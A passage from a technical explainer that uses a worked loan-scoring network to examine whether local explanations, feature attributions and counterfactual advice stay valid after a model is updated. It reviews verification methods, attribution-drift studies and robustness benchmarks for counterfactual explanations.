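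| Half-width within which the old formula is off by at most 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

An exact formula has no margin for error, so almost any change to the weights behind it makes it false. The first rule can still hold after a small change. Among the applicants it covers, the lowest score is at (0.6, 0.7), where h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 0. The update lowers this score from 0.1 to 0.04. The rule would hold for any weight on h1 above 5/3, but at 1.6 the bank would refuse that applicant.

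Some exact formulas also still hold. For applicants whose income and savings add up to 1 or less, h1 is off and its weight has no effect, so every explanation is as exact as before.

### How much accuracy an old explanation can lose

Let g be an old surrogate, and suppose its error on some region is at most e. If the old and new scores differ by at most η there, then for every applicant in the region

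|f′(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f′(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ η + e

The surrogate's error can therefore grow by at most η. In the square of half-width 0.15 around our applicant, the old formula was off by at most 0.1. The update lowers each score by 0.2·h1, which is largest at the upper right corner, where h1 is 0.7, so η is 0.14. The bound on the error is therefore 0.24. The actual maximum is 0.18, because the old formula's error was largest at the upper left corner, where the update lowers the score by only 0.08.

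The bound can also show that a rule still holds after the update. If the lowest score among the applicants the rule covers is above η, none of them can lose their approval. But the test can miss rules that still hold. For the rule with the income threshold of 0.6, η is 0.2, because an applicant at (1, 1) loses that much, while the lowest score was only 0.1. The test therefore can't confirm this rule, even though it still holds. It fails because the applicants who lose the most had scores well above the approval cutoff.

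A small η limits the change in scores but not the change in weights. Suppose the bank had instead changed the second unit to ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.02), which moves no score by more than 0.02. This unit switches off for the applicant at (0.71, 0.70). Her score rises from 0.31 to 0.32, and her exact weights change from (1, 3) to (2, 2). The old formula is still a good approximation, predicting her new score to within 0.01, but its weights differ substantially from the new ones.

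### Bounding the difference between two models

An auditor with black-box access can query both models and record the largest difference she finds between their outputs. This shows only that η is at least that large because, as with fidelity certificates, a larger difference may occur on inputs she never queries. She also needs the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn, or at least its stored outputs.

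How often two models disagree is easier to estimate because it is an average. In our example, the update changes the decision for 2.0% of evenly spread applicants. For a rule that covers 15% of applicants, precision can therefore fall by at most 2.0/15, or about 13 percentage points. For the rule with the income threshold of 0.5, it actually fell by 1.2 points. One set of comparisons can limit the possible loss of precision for many rules, but the limit is loose for rules that cover few people.

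A program that has the weights of both networks can prove a bound on η. *ReluDiff* (2020) aims to verify that, for two networks with similar structures, the modified network's outputs stay within a given distance of the original's. *DiffRNN* (2020) does this for recurrent networks by pairing each unit with its counterpart and bounding the differences layer by layer.

The loan network shows why pairing helps. In the square of half-width 0.15, the old score ranges from −0.5 to 0.7 and the new one from −0.52 to 0.56. From these ranges alone, we can conclude only that the scores differ by at most 1.22. When we pair the units, everything in the difference cancels except 0.2·h1, which gives the correct maximum of 0.14. But pairing helps little when the bank switches to a network of a different design, because the units no longer correspond.

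Many proofs that two networks are equivalent cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of equivalence based on the network's confidence, which allows guarantees over large parts of the input space. Its motivating case is a network that engineers validate, then prune and retrain before deployment.

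Checking the old explanation on the new model can take fewer queries than finding a new one. For an exact formula, one query at a random point in the applicant's linear region reveals a change in the formula with probability 1, if the arithmetic is exact. At (0.85, 0.62), for example, the old formula predicts 0.21 but the updated network returns 0.116. By comparison, OpenAPI took about 8,000 queries to find a new formula for a 784-pixel picture. Checking that a rule still has 95% precision takes 59 fresh applicants, all of whom must get the predicted decision.

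After an update, a sufficient explanation can be rechecked with one verifier query, which tests whether the listed features still guarantee the decision. Finding the explanation took one query per feature. A single query can still be slow for a large network, and a bank with a million stored explanations would have to run a million of them. An explanation that is still sufficient may no longer be minimal, since an update can make one of its features unnecessary.

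### When predictions barely move but attributions do

Many explainers give each feature an attribution, a number that measures how much it contributed to the prediction. A common choice is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. In a piecewise linear network, the gradient consists of the weights in the exact local formula.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two models can make all the same decisions and have almost unrelated gradients. Suppose a new loan model gives applicants a score of 1 + x2 if the old network approves them and x2 − 2 if it refuses them, with a steep ramp joining the two next to the decision boundary. No decision changes, but the gradient is now (0, 1) nearly everywhere, so income appears not to matter.

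Black and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained 500 neural networks on each of five tabular datasets with different random seeds, and another 500 with a single training record removed. They then compared pairs of models by the five features with the largest gradients in each.

| Dataset | Cases where some pair of models disagrees (new seed) | Top five shared, new seed | Top five shared, one record removed | Top five shared by different cases in one model |
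|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57% | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Adult income | 8.7% | 83% | 89% | 46% |
| Seizures | 6.0% | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 76% | 91% | 55% |

On the seizure data, a new seed changed the top features of a case about as much as switching to a different case, although the models disagreed on few predictions. The German credit figures are harder to interpret because some of the explanations probably changed along with the decisions.

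Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, remove this ambiguity by comparing attributions only where two models predict the same class. They trained 100 networks for each of three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training data and the units randomly dropped during training. They still found models that relied on different features for the same prediction. New starting weights generally caused the most disagreement about the top features on tabular data, while the three sources differed less on images.

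Black and colleagues suggest combining the models into a selective ensemble, which returns the majority's prediction if the majority is statistically significant and otherwise abstains. At the 5% level, an ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time if each class were equally likely. Ensembles of ten or more models never gave conflicting predictions on the test data. With 20 models, they abstained on 16.5% of German credit cases and at most 3.1% of cases in each of the other four datasets.

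Averaging the models' gradients also made the explanations more alike, but the formal guarantee covers only the predictions. And the average explains the ensemble, so a bank that deploys a single network can't use it to explain that network's decisions.

### What changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower task. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They highlighted the areas that supported each prediction with two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning overlapped.

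| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's explanations look the most stable with one method and DenseNet201's with the other. A vendor could therefore make a network look more stable by reporting only the more favourable method. Both results can be correct, because the methods measure different things. Both methods use activations inside the network, so their maps can change when its hidden layers change, even if its outputs stay the same.

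In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked attributions while fine-tuning two small language models on two text classification tasks for five epochs (passes through the training data). After each epoch, Dhayalkar ranked the words in the same 500 texts by attribution and measured drift as 1 minus the rank correlation with the previous epoch. Drift fell early in training. The "stabilization point" is the first epoch at which the average of that epoch's drift and the next epoch's is no higher than the run's median drift.

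This point was epoch 3 in every run, but the definition makes that almost inevitable. Five epochs give four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If these values fall steadily, their median is the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4, so epoch 3 meets the condition exactly and epoch 2 fails it. Getting epoch 3 in every run therefore shows little more than that drift kept falling.

In a second, more informative experiment, Dhayalkar added a label-revealing marker to 80% of the training texts. The share of attribution on this marker peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on clean texts stayed fairly high. Accuracy was still a partial warning, since one model peaked at 84.6% on one task, compared with 88.9% without the marker. Attributions can evidently stabilize while a model relies on a shortcut.

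Switching to a different type of model can change explanations more than retraining the same type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. SHAP values mostly agreed between models of the same type, and the disagreement was concentrated between types, such as tree-based and linear models.

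Exactly computed SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs for the inputs it receives, so if two models have different SHAP values on the same background data, their outputs must differ somewhere. The models may reach the same decisions with different scores, or their outputs may differ on combinations of features that aren't in the dataset.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) turns such comparisons into a routine check on updates. It replaces one feature at a time with a reference value, such as the feature's average, and takes the drop in the score as that feature's attribution. It does this for the old and new models and takes the difference between their attributions.

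With a reference of 0.5, our applicant's old attributions are 0.4 for income and 0.3 for savings, and her new ones are 0.34 and 0.28. The changes of −0.06 and −0.02 add up to −0.08, which equals the change in her score. With a reference of zero, each attribution falls by 0.08, so their total change is twice the actual change in her score. Hemmat and Fatemi call the size of this mismatch the conservation error and treat a large value as a warning that the attributions may mislead.

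The tests covered 45 updates, three for each combination of five model types and three datasets. None of the models was a neural network. In five cases where the change should have made no difference, such as a different nearest-neighbour search algorithm, the top ten features stayed the same and the conservation error was zero. When the kernel of a support vector machine was changed on breast cancer data, the size of the attribution change had a correlation of 0.998 with the size of the score change. This shows that attributions changed most where scores did, but not that the method identified the right features.

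For random forests, the attribution changes had an average total size of 36.2 and a conservation error of 29.6, so they accounted poorly for the change in scores. Hemmat and Fatemi blame interactions between features, but the scale they used may also have contributed. They convert probabilities to log-odds and add 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero, so a probability of 1 becomes a score of 20.7 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Forests often return exactly 0 or 1, where a tiny change in probability can change the score greatly.

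The method takes little compute and needs only black-box access. For 256 pictures with 64 pixels each, it queries each model on 16,384 altered pictures per reference. But it can miss a change that the test data don't reveal. For example, it would miss the earlier update that approved everyone using the unlaunched app. That feature is zero in every past application and in the reference, so every attribution would stay the same.

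### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that even a correct comparison of explanations doesn't fully account for a shift in a language model's behaviour. An explanation of the new model alone can't show whether the model relied on a feature before the update. Explanations of both the old and new models can show what changed, but not whether that change caused the new behaviour, or whether this particular update was responsible rather than further training in general.

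Their main example is a half-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the share of answers recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. For one prompt, "headache" had the highest attribution in the new model, but subtracting the old model's attributions showed that "mild" had gained the most. So far, this is Delta-Audit's approach applied to words.

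The researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they fine-tuned a placebo copy of the model in the same way, but on correct medical advice. Its rate of urgent-care recommendations didn't change significantly, so fine-tuning on medical text was not enough to produce the drop. In the second, they copied the old model's activations at one late layer into the new model, which raised the new model's rate by 11.8 percentage points. Copying at an early layer had no significant effect, and copying from the new model into the old one lowered the old model's rate by 18.3 points. These copying results are much better evidence of a cause than a difference in attributions.

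Copying activations had similar effects in larger models, but Ciaperoni and colleagues chose the layer partly by judgement. For these models, the similarity measure that had identified the late layer selected the last layer, where copying trivially reproduces the old outputs. The researchers switched to a modified measure, but for two of the three larger models they didn't use the layer it ranked first.

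A placebo can also help when a model's inner workings aren't accessible. In another test, the researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, but the model trained on bad medical advice hardly reacted. A placebo trained on creative writing didn't react significantly either, and the difference between the two was −3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 7.5. The researchers conclude that the lost sensitivity isn't specific to the medical training. The interval is too wide to establish that, but the data don't support blaming the medical training either.

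How much of this testing a bank needs depends on what it wants to know. Delta-Audit is a reasonable first check of whether an update changed how the model uses its inputs, and it covers many cases with little computation. To claim that a particular change in training caused the difference, the bank needs at least a placebo, such as a network retrained on the old data with a new seed, because Black and colleagues' results show how much retraining alone can change explanations. Delta-Audit's users can add such a model, whereas tests that copy activations require access to the model's internals.

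For piecewise linear networks, the change can also have an exact explanation of its own. The difference between two such networks is itself piecewise linear, so the methods for exact formulas apply to it. In our example, the difference is

f′(x) − f(x) = −0.2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The difference between the two networks has two linear regions, while each network has four. The update lowers the output for applicants whose income and savings add up to more than 1, by a fifth of the excess, and doesn't change it for anyone else. Comparing the two sets of weights for one applicant would not reveal this. The difference is not always simpler than the networks, because the difference between two unrelated networks can have more regions than either network.

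### When an explanation ought to change

After the update, the correct weights for our applicant are (0.8, 2.8). An explainer that still returned (1, 3) would be stable but wrong. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score that is close to 1 when attributions hardly change between versions of a model. A high score is desirable only if the model's relevant behaviour also stayed the same.

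The bank has to know how much its explainer varies on an unchanged model before it can tell a correct change from a fault. In the two four-sample runs of LIME, the weight on income differed by 0.25 on the same network. The update changed the true weight by only 0.2, so comparing one LIME run from before the update with one from after could not reliably detect the change.

The next step is to test both explanations on the new model. If the new explanation predicts the model's scores clearly better, as the new formula does here, the change was correct. If both predict equally well, the explainer may have returned another of several valid descriptions, such as a different minimal set of features. An explanation of the hidden units can correctly change even when no score does. This would happen if the bank switched to the equivalent network whose second unit is off for our applicant.

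An explanation of a past decision still holds after the bank replaces the network, provided the bank records which version made the decision. Advice about what to change before reapplying may no longer hold, because it depends on the network in use when the applicant returns.

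## Can a counterfactual explanation be guaranteed to survive an update?

An applicant can follow a counterfactual explanation exactly and still be refused if the bank updates its network in the meantime. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.5, whose score is −0.2. It correctly tells her that savings of 0.58 would have been enough, since they would have raised her score to 0.04. While she saves, the bank makes the update from the previous section, changing the weight on h1 from 2 to 1.8. When she reapplies with savings of 0.58, her score is −0.036, and the bank refuses her again.

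Counterfactual explanations that ask for the smallest possible change are especially fragile, because they stop just past the boundary between refusal and approval. In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) used a solver to compute such explanations for networks trained on four datasets about income, credit and reoffending. After they retrained the networks, only 22% to 63% of the explanations still worked, depending on the dataset.

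The bank could have advised savings of 0.7 instead. Then h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0.1 and the score is 0.4. If the two output weights and the output constant each move by at most δ, the score can fall by at most 0.5δ + 0.1δ + δ = 1.6δ, so the applicant is certain of approval if δ is below 0.25. For savings of 0.58, the same calculation gives a limit of only 0.025. But to follow the safer advice, she must save another 0.2 instead of another 0.08, two and a half times as much.

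Researchers have proposed several guarantees of this kind. They differ mainly in which updates they cover.

### Surviving the worst small change

ROAR (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) looks for advice that would still work after the most unfavourable change to a linear model, when each weight and the constant can change by no more than a chosen limit. Near our applicant, the network's exact formula is x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5. With a limit of 0.2, the worst case is 0.8·x1 + 2.8·x2 − 2.7, and she would need savings of 0.74. The bank's actual update changes the formula to 0.8·x1 + 2.8·x2 − 2.3, so savings of 0.6 are enough. The update lowers both weights by 0.2, as in the worst case, but raises the constant by 0.2 instead of lowering it.

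For a neural network, ROAR applies this method to a LIME surrogate, and a limit on changes to the surrogate's weights does not limit changes to the network.

Jiang and colleagues replace each network parameter θ with the interval from θ − δ to θ + δ, which turns the score of any given application into an interval too. If every score in that interval leads to approval, the advice survives every update in which no parameter moves by more than δ. To check this, a solver finds the lowest possible score by treating the on/off state of each hidden unit as a variable that is 0 or 1. The proof needs no assumption about which updates are likely, but it requires the updated network to have the same architecture.

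The guarantee gets much weaker once the hidden units' parameters can move as well. The loan network has nine parameters, counting the constant of zero in h2. With savings of 0.7, the lowest possible score is 0.4 − 9.1δ, so the limit on δ falls from 0.25 to 0.044. If every parameter can move by 0.2, no application in the square is guaranteed approval, because even the best one has a worst-case score of −0.7. The bank's real update moved one parameter by 0.2, and our applicant's score with savings of 0.7 fell only to 0.3.

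Jiang and colleagues also define a strict version, which requires that no permitted update would approve the applicant as she is. In our example, where only the output parameters move, this fails once δ reaches 0.125. Above that, some permitted updates would approve her with her present savings of 0.5, so the extra saving would have been unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues consider the strict version unnecessary in many applications, which seems reasonable, since she still gets the loan.

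Their program RNCE generates advice by searching the training data for the record closest to the applicant that passes the interval test. It can then move from that record towards the applicant as long as the test still succeeds. If any training record passes, RNCE will always return advice that passes. It needs both the weights and the training data, so an outside adviser couldn't run it.

### Choosing a limit on parameter changes

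The bank has to choose δ before it knows what the update will be. If it only adjusts its existing network with a little new data, it can make a few trial updates and measure how far the parameters move. If it retrains from scratch, Jiang and colleagues consider any such limit unrealistic, because the new parameters can be arbitrarily far from the old ones.

In the loan network, for example, swapping the two hidden units along with their weights leaves every applicant's score unchanged. But the swap changes the first output weight from 2 to −1, so the distance between the two sets of parameters is 3. A network retrained from a new random start may well learn similar units in a different order.

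For full retraining, Jiang and colleagues therefore tune δ by retraining several networks and raising δ until all the counterfactuals for a validation set survive. With δ chosen this way, all of RNCE's counterfactuals survived retraining on all four datasets. This is good evidence that a safety margin helps, but the proof doesn't explain the result, because the retrained networks may not be within δ of the original.

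In the same experiments, adding the margin required larger changes to the input. On the HELOC credit data, the smallest change that reversed the decision averaged 0.014, summed over features scaled from 0 to 1. The provably robust method with the smallest changes needed 0.031 for the tuned δ and 0.049 for a larger δ based on trial updates. RNCE needed about 0.08 and 0.15, partly because it starts from real records, which makes its advice more realistic. ROAR needed 0.454. On the other three datasets, between 2% and 5% of ROAR's advice failed the interval test at the larger δ, although ROAR had been given that δ as its target.

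### Surviving most random changes

APΔS (Marzari et al., 2024) tests advice against random parameter changes instead of the worst one. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran it with 1,378 random changes per test. If the advice survives all of them, we can be 99.9% confident that it survives at least 99.5% of changes drawn the same way. The auditor who certified a rule with 59 random applicants used the same reasoning, but sampled applicants instead of changes to a network.

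For our applicant with savings of 0.7, accepting failure in 0.5% of cases raises the limit on the three output parameters only from 0.25 to about 0.29. The gain should be larger in a network with thousands of parameters, where random changes mostly cancel out while worst-case changes add up. But retraining moves parameters together in whatever direction fits the new data better, not at random, so the 99.5% guarantee does not apply to a retrained network.

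### Limiting changes in output

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, drop the limit on parameters and make assumptions about outputs instead. They call a model change "naturally occurring" if it meets three conditions:

- At every input, the updated model's output equals the old model's on average over the possible updates.
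- No possible model's output changes faster than a known rate γ as the input changes.
- On realistic inputs, the output varies little from one possible update to another.

Their measure of robustness, called stability, uses k random points x_i drawn from a normal distribution around the advised application x:

R = average of [m(x_i) − γ·‖x − x_i‖]

Here m is the old model's probability of approval and ‖x − x_i‖ is the distance to the sampled point. If M is the updated model and σ the standard deviation of the samples, they prove that

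P(M(x) ≥ R − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−k·ε² / (8·(γ_m + γ)²·σ²))

where γ_m is the old model's maximum rate of change. So if R − ε is at least 0.5, the updated model will approve the applicant with high probability. The proof has two steps. Because M can't change faster than γ, its output at x is at least its output at any sampled point minus γ times the distance. The proof then averages this over the samples and replaces the new model's average output with the old model's, at a cost of at most ε.

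The second step also assumes that, for every possible update, the new model's expected output around x is within ε/2 of the old model's. By the formula, the bank can then make the probability of failure as small as it likes by drawing more samples, which reduces the error in estimating the averages. More samples don't limit the size of an update, so the guarantee doesn't cover updates that break this assumption.

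We can check this on the loan network by converting scores to probabilities, which gives γ = 0.79, and using σ = 0.1. With savings of 0.7, the average probability nearby is 0.59 and the average penalty for distance is 0.10, so R is 0.49 and there is no guarantee. With savings of 0.8, R is 0.55. If ε is 0.05 and k is 1,000, the probability of failure is at most about four in a million, provided that every update changes the average probability nearby by less than 0.025. The bank's update lowers it by 0.027, so the theorem doesn't cover this update, although the bank would still comfortably approve the applicant, with a score of 0.58.

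The penalty also grows with the number of features, because random points are then further away. With 100 features and the same γ and σ, the penalty would be about 0.79, and no advice could reach an R of 0.5. A smaller σ would reduce the penalty, but the assumption about averages would then have to hold in a smaller neighbourhood.

Since γ is usually unknown, Hamman and colleagues replace γ·‖x − x_i‖ with |m(x) − m(x_i)| in practice. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to this version, which is the one they tested. It still worked well. On HELOC, 39% of the smallest-change advice survived retraining with a new random seed. Adjusting the advice until it was stable raised this to 98%, but also raised the average change required from 0.40 to 1.02. When they instead picked stable records from the dataset, only 84% survived, and the average change required was 2.50.

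### Why some limit is unavoidable

Hamman and colleagues also prove that no advice can survive every update that leaves a model nearly unchanged. For any piece of advice, there is a new model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but reverses the decision at and around the advised application. For example, the bank could add a rule that refuses anyone with an income between 0.79 and 0.81 and savings between 0.69 and 0.71. This would change the decision for at most 0.04% of evenly spread applicants, including our applicant with savings of 0.7.

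Knowing that an update changes few decisions is therefore not enough to protect a particular applicant. The bank could cause this problem without bad intentions, for example by adding a fraud rule aimed at people who follow published advice too exactly.

### Letting the bank list its updates

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduces BetaRCE, a program that requires the bank to specify which updates it expects, such as retraining on a resampled dataset, with a new seed or with a different number of layers. BetaRCE then trains a sample of such models and tests the advice on each. It works with any type of model and uses the same sample for every applicant.

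A counterfactual is (δ, α)-robust if, with confidence α, it survives at least a share δ of the updates on the list. Here δ is a probability, whereas above it was the limit on parameter changes. BetaRCE starts with a prior distribution for the share of updates the counterfactual survives and revises it after testing the counterfactual on each model, which gives a range of plausible values. The counterfactual passes if the lower end of that range is at least δ.

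Stępka and colleagues prove that advice that passes this test meets the definition, and they derive the highest δ that a given number of models can support. In most of their experiments, they used 32 models to support a δ of 0.9 with 95% confidence. All 32 have to approve the applicant, because a single refusal pushes the lower end of the range below 0.9. A higher δ requires many more models. By the simpler calculation we used for rules, a δ of 0.95 would require 59 retrained models and a δ of 0.99 would require 299.

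If the advice fails the test, BetaRCE searches outwards from it until it finds an application that passes. The theorem covers the test but not this search, which tries many candidates on the same 32 models. The search does no harm if only savings can change. Each model then has its own savings threshold, and BetaRCE picks a value just above the highest of the 32. A further model has only a 1 in 33 chance of having a higher threshold. With many features, the search can try many more directions, so it may find an application that happens to suit these 32 models better than it suits other models.

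This may explain why, on HELOC with resampled training data and a δ of 0.9, the advice survived only 88.0% of updates on average. Stępka and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the confidence level. But if 95% of the advice really had a survival rate of at least 90%, most of it would have to be close to that minimum for the average to be 88%. When Kostrzewa and Zięba ran APΔS, they guarded against the problem by checking the finished advice on fresh parameter changes. They could certify 99% of requests on one dataset but only 78% on another.

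The guarantee also covers only the kinds of retraining the bank has listed. If the bank lists only new seeds and then retrains on resampled data, the theorem no longer applies. In tests of such mismatches, the survival rate sometimes fell modestly, by up to 4 percentage points.

### Eight kinds of update

Until recently, researchers mostly tested each method on the updates it was designed for, so their results weren't comparable. In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba published a benchmark that tests every method on the same updates. They trained five networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, on each of four datasets (breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC). They then made 25 versions of each network for each of eight kinds of update, or 1,000 changed models per dataset. No method had access to these models when it generated or tuned its advice.

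| Kind of update | Construction | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Retrain on a random resample of the data | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Change the network's width and depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Retrain with a new random seed | 4.57% |
| Label update | Flip 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Change the optimiser and its settings | 3.10% |
| Data addition | Add 25% to 100% of a reserved pool of records | 2.18% |
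| Data deletion | Delete 1%, 5% or 10% of the records | 1.87% |
| Bounded perturbation | Move parameters randomly by up to 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

The parameter guarantees therefore cover the updates that change the fewest predictions. Retraining on a resample changes five times as many.

The next table shows the percentage of advice that survived, averaged over all eight kinds of update. It counts only advice that worked on the original network. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of the feature's typical spread.

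| Method | Breast tumours | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC | Distance on HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter (unprotected) | 67.8 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 52.1 | 0.435 |
| Nearest neighbour (unprotected) | 94.8 | 85.9 | 82.0 | 83.1 | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 58.5 | 83.5 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 0.363 |
| RBR | 77.1 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 66.8 | 0.487 |
| ROAR with LIME | 94.9 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.477 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 0.920 |
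| RNCE | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.367 |

Wachter's method looks for a small change that reverses the decision, and the nearest-neighbour method returns the closest training record with the desired outcome. RBR uses a statistical model of the data around the applicant to protect against shifts in that data.

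On the breast tumour data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived bounded parameter perturbations, but only 16% survived a change of architecture and 11% a new initialisation. Its certificate covers only the perturbations, so the other results don't contradict it. APΔS did much better on wine and HELOC, probably because it protected against larger parameter changes there. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit on these changes by measuring how far the parameters moved in one pass through some new data. The breast tumour data had only 57 new records, enough for eight training steps, which gave a limit of about 0.0075. On HELOC, with 829 new records, it was about 0.048.

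In a small side test, Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the distance between independently initialised networks to set limits large enough for full retraining. With these limits, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.96, APΔS found no advice for any of the applications they tried.

RNCE's certificate covered parameter changes of up to 0.005, which is smaller than even some of the bounded perturbations in the benchmark. Yet 98% to 99% of RNCE's advice also survived the updates that retrained or replaced the network. Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that the survival rate depends on their retraining procedures, and that another procedure could invalidate much of the advice without contradicting the certificate. A bank could reasonably choose RNCE on this evidence, but it shouldn't tell customers that the survival rate is proved.

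RobX, the most robust method in the benchmark, relies on a rule of thumb instead of a certificate. Dutta and colleagues designed it in 2022 for models made of many decision trees. It samples points around the advised application, averages the model's probability of approval across them, and subtracts the standard deviation. If the result is below a threshold, RobX moves the advice towards a training record that passes the same test. At least 99.4% of its advice survived each kind of update on each dataset.

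The strict version of RobX requires the largest changes of any method, often larger than necessary. On HELOC, its changes were 43% larger than the balanced version's, though both had a survival rate of 100%. On wine, the balanced version's counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than RNCE's and more likely to survive. A large change doesn't guarantee robustness. On diabetes, the nearest-neighbour method changed the inputs more than BetaRCE did, but its survival rate was 13 percentage points lower.

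A survival rate of 100% is still an average from an experiment. If one applicant's explanation survives all 25 versions of an update, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would survive at least about 89% of such updates. The benchmark also doesn't test updates that reflect changes in the world. Its added records come from the same dataset as the old ones, and its flipped labels are random. If a recession changed which borrowers repay, the border could move much further, and always in the same direction.

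### Advice that never worked

The survival rates in the table leave out two kinds of failure. A method may return no advice, or it may return advice that doesn't work even on the current network. Coverage is the share of requests for which a method returns advice, and base validity is the share of that advice that works on the current network. A method could have a survival rate of 100% even if it answered only one applicant in a hundred, or if most of its advice was wrong from the start.

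ROAR's results on the wine data show how misleading this can be. Its survival rate was 93.1%, but its base validity was only 72.8%, so more than a quarter of its advice would have failed even without an update. This is because ROAR relies on LIME's surrogate, which can put the border in the wrong place. Multiplying coverage, base validity and survival gives the share of requests that led to advice that worked both before and after the update. That share was 67.8% for ROAR, compared with 82.0% for the unprotected nearest-neighbour method.

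On breast tumours, APΔS lost coverage because it ran out of time on about one request in ten, which lowers its overall rate from 58.5% to 53.1%. For most other methods, coverage and base validity were both close to 100%, so the survival rate was a fair summary.

Results for the same method can also vary widely between studies. Stępka and colleagues found that about 41% of ROAR's advice on diabetes data survived, compared with 93% in the benchmark. In their experiments, ROAR's recommended changes totaled 10.9 on average across at most nine features, each scaled from 0 to 1, so much of the advice must have involved values outside the range of the data. They tried several settings for ROAR and reported the most robust one, so a bank can't assume that a published rate will hold for its own implementation.

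### Updates after data deletion

A bank doesn't choose all of its model updates. Stępka and colleagues mention privacy laws and data expiry policies, which can oblige it to remove people's records and retrain without them. The advice given to one applicant could then fail because someone else used a legal right to have their data removed.

Randomly deleting training records seems to disrupt a model less than retraining it with a new seed. In the benchmark, deleting up to 10% of the records changed 1.87% of predictions when the network started from the same initial weights, while using a new seed with no deletions changed 4.57%. Hamman and colleagues found a similar pattern. On HELOC, 38.8% of the smallest-change advice survived a new seed, and 35.2% survived a new seed combined with the deletion of 1% of the records. A bank that has to retrain after a deletion can therefore avoid much of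 the disruption by reusing the original seed.

These experiments deleted records at random, but the people who request deletion may have something in common. If many of them had high incomes and low savings and had been refused, the network would lose most of its information about applicants like ours. None of the guarantees above addresses this directly, although BetaRCE could if the bank included such deletions in its list.

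Deletion also raises a problem for methods that use training records as counterfactuals. RNCE can return an exact copy of another customer's record. If that customer later asks the bank to delete her data, a letter to someone else may still contain the copy.

### Keeping promises and correcting mistakes

A bank sometimes needs to change its decisions, and durable advice makes that harder. Suppose defaults rise and the bank changes the constant in the original network from −0.5 to −0.95. The applicant who raised her savings to 0.7 now scores −0.05, so she is refused despite having saved. The bank hasn't broken its guarantee, which covered only changes of less than 0.25.

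The bank could try to train the new network so that its past counterfactuals still hold. Jiang and colleagues cite a method by Ferrario and Loi that adds these counterfactuals to the training data, but Stępka and colleagues warn that it may affect the model's performance. In the loan network, for example, raising the weight on h1 from 2 to 2.2 would bring our applicant's score up to 0.05. But it would also approve somebody with an income of 0.7 and savings of 0.75, to whom the bank had promised nothing and whom the tighter policy was meant to refuse.

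Some advice should not survive an update. The network in an earlier example added 2 to the score of everybody who applied through a new mobile app. For our original applicant, the easiest advice from that network would be to use the app, which would raise her score from −0.2 to 1.8 without any saving. By the calculation at the start of this section, this advice would survive changes of up to 0.69 in each output parameter, compared with 0.25 for savings of 0.7. The worst advice therefore has the largest margin because of the network's flaw. A bank that guaranteed this advice would have to keep approving people for using the app even after it found the mistake.

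The bank could instead promise a decision by keeping the old network and using it for anyone who follows its advice within, say, six months. This promise holds under any update, even one aimed at a particular applicant, because the new network doesn't make the decision. The applicant could also follow the advice to save only 0.08, since she would no longer need a margin. The bank would bear the cost if the old network turned out to be too generous, and it would need to state in advance which faults, such as the one with the app, release it from the promise.
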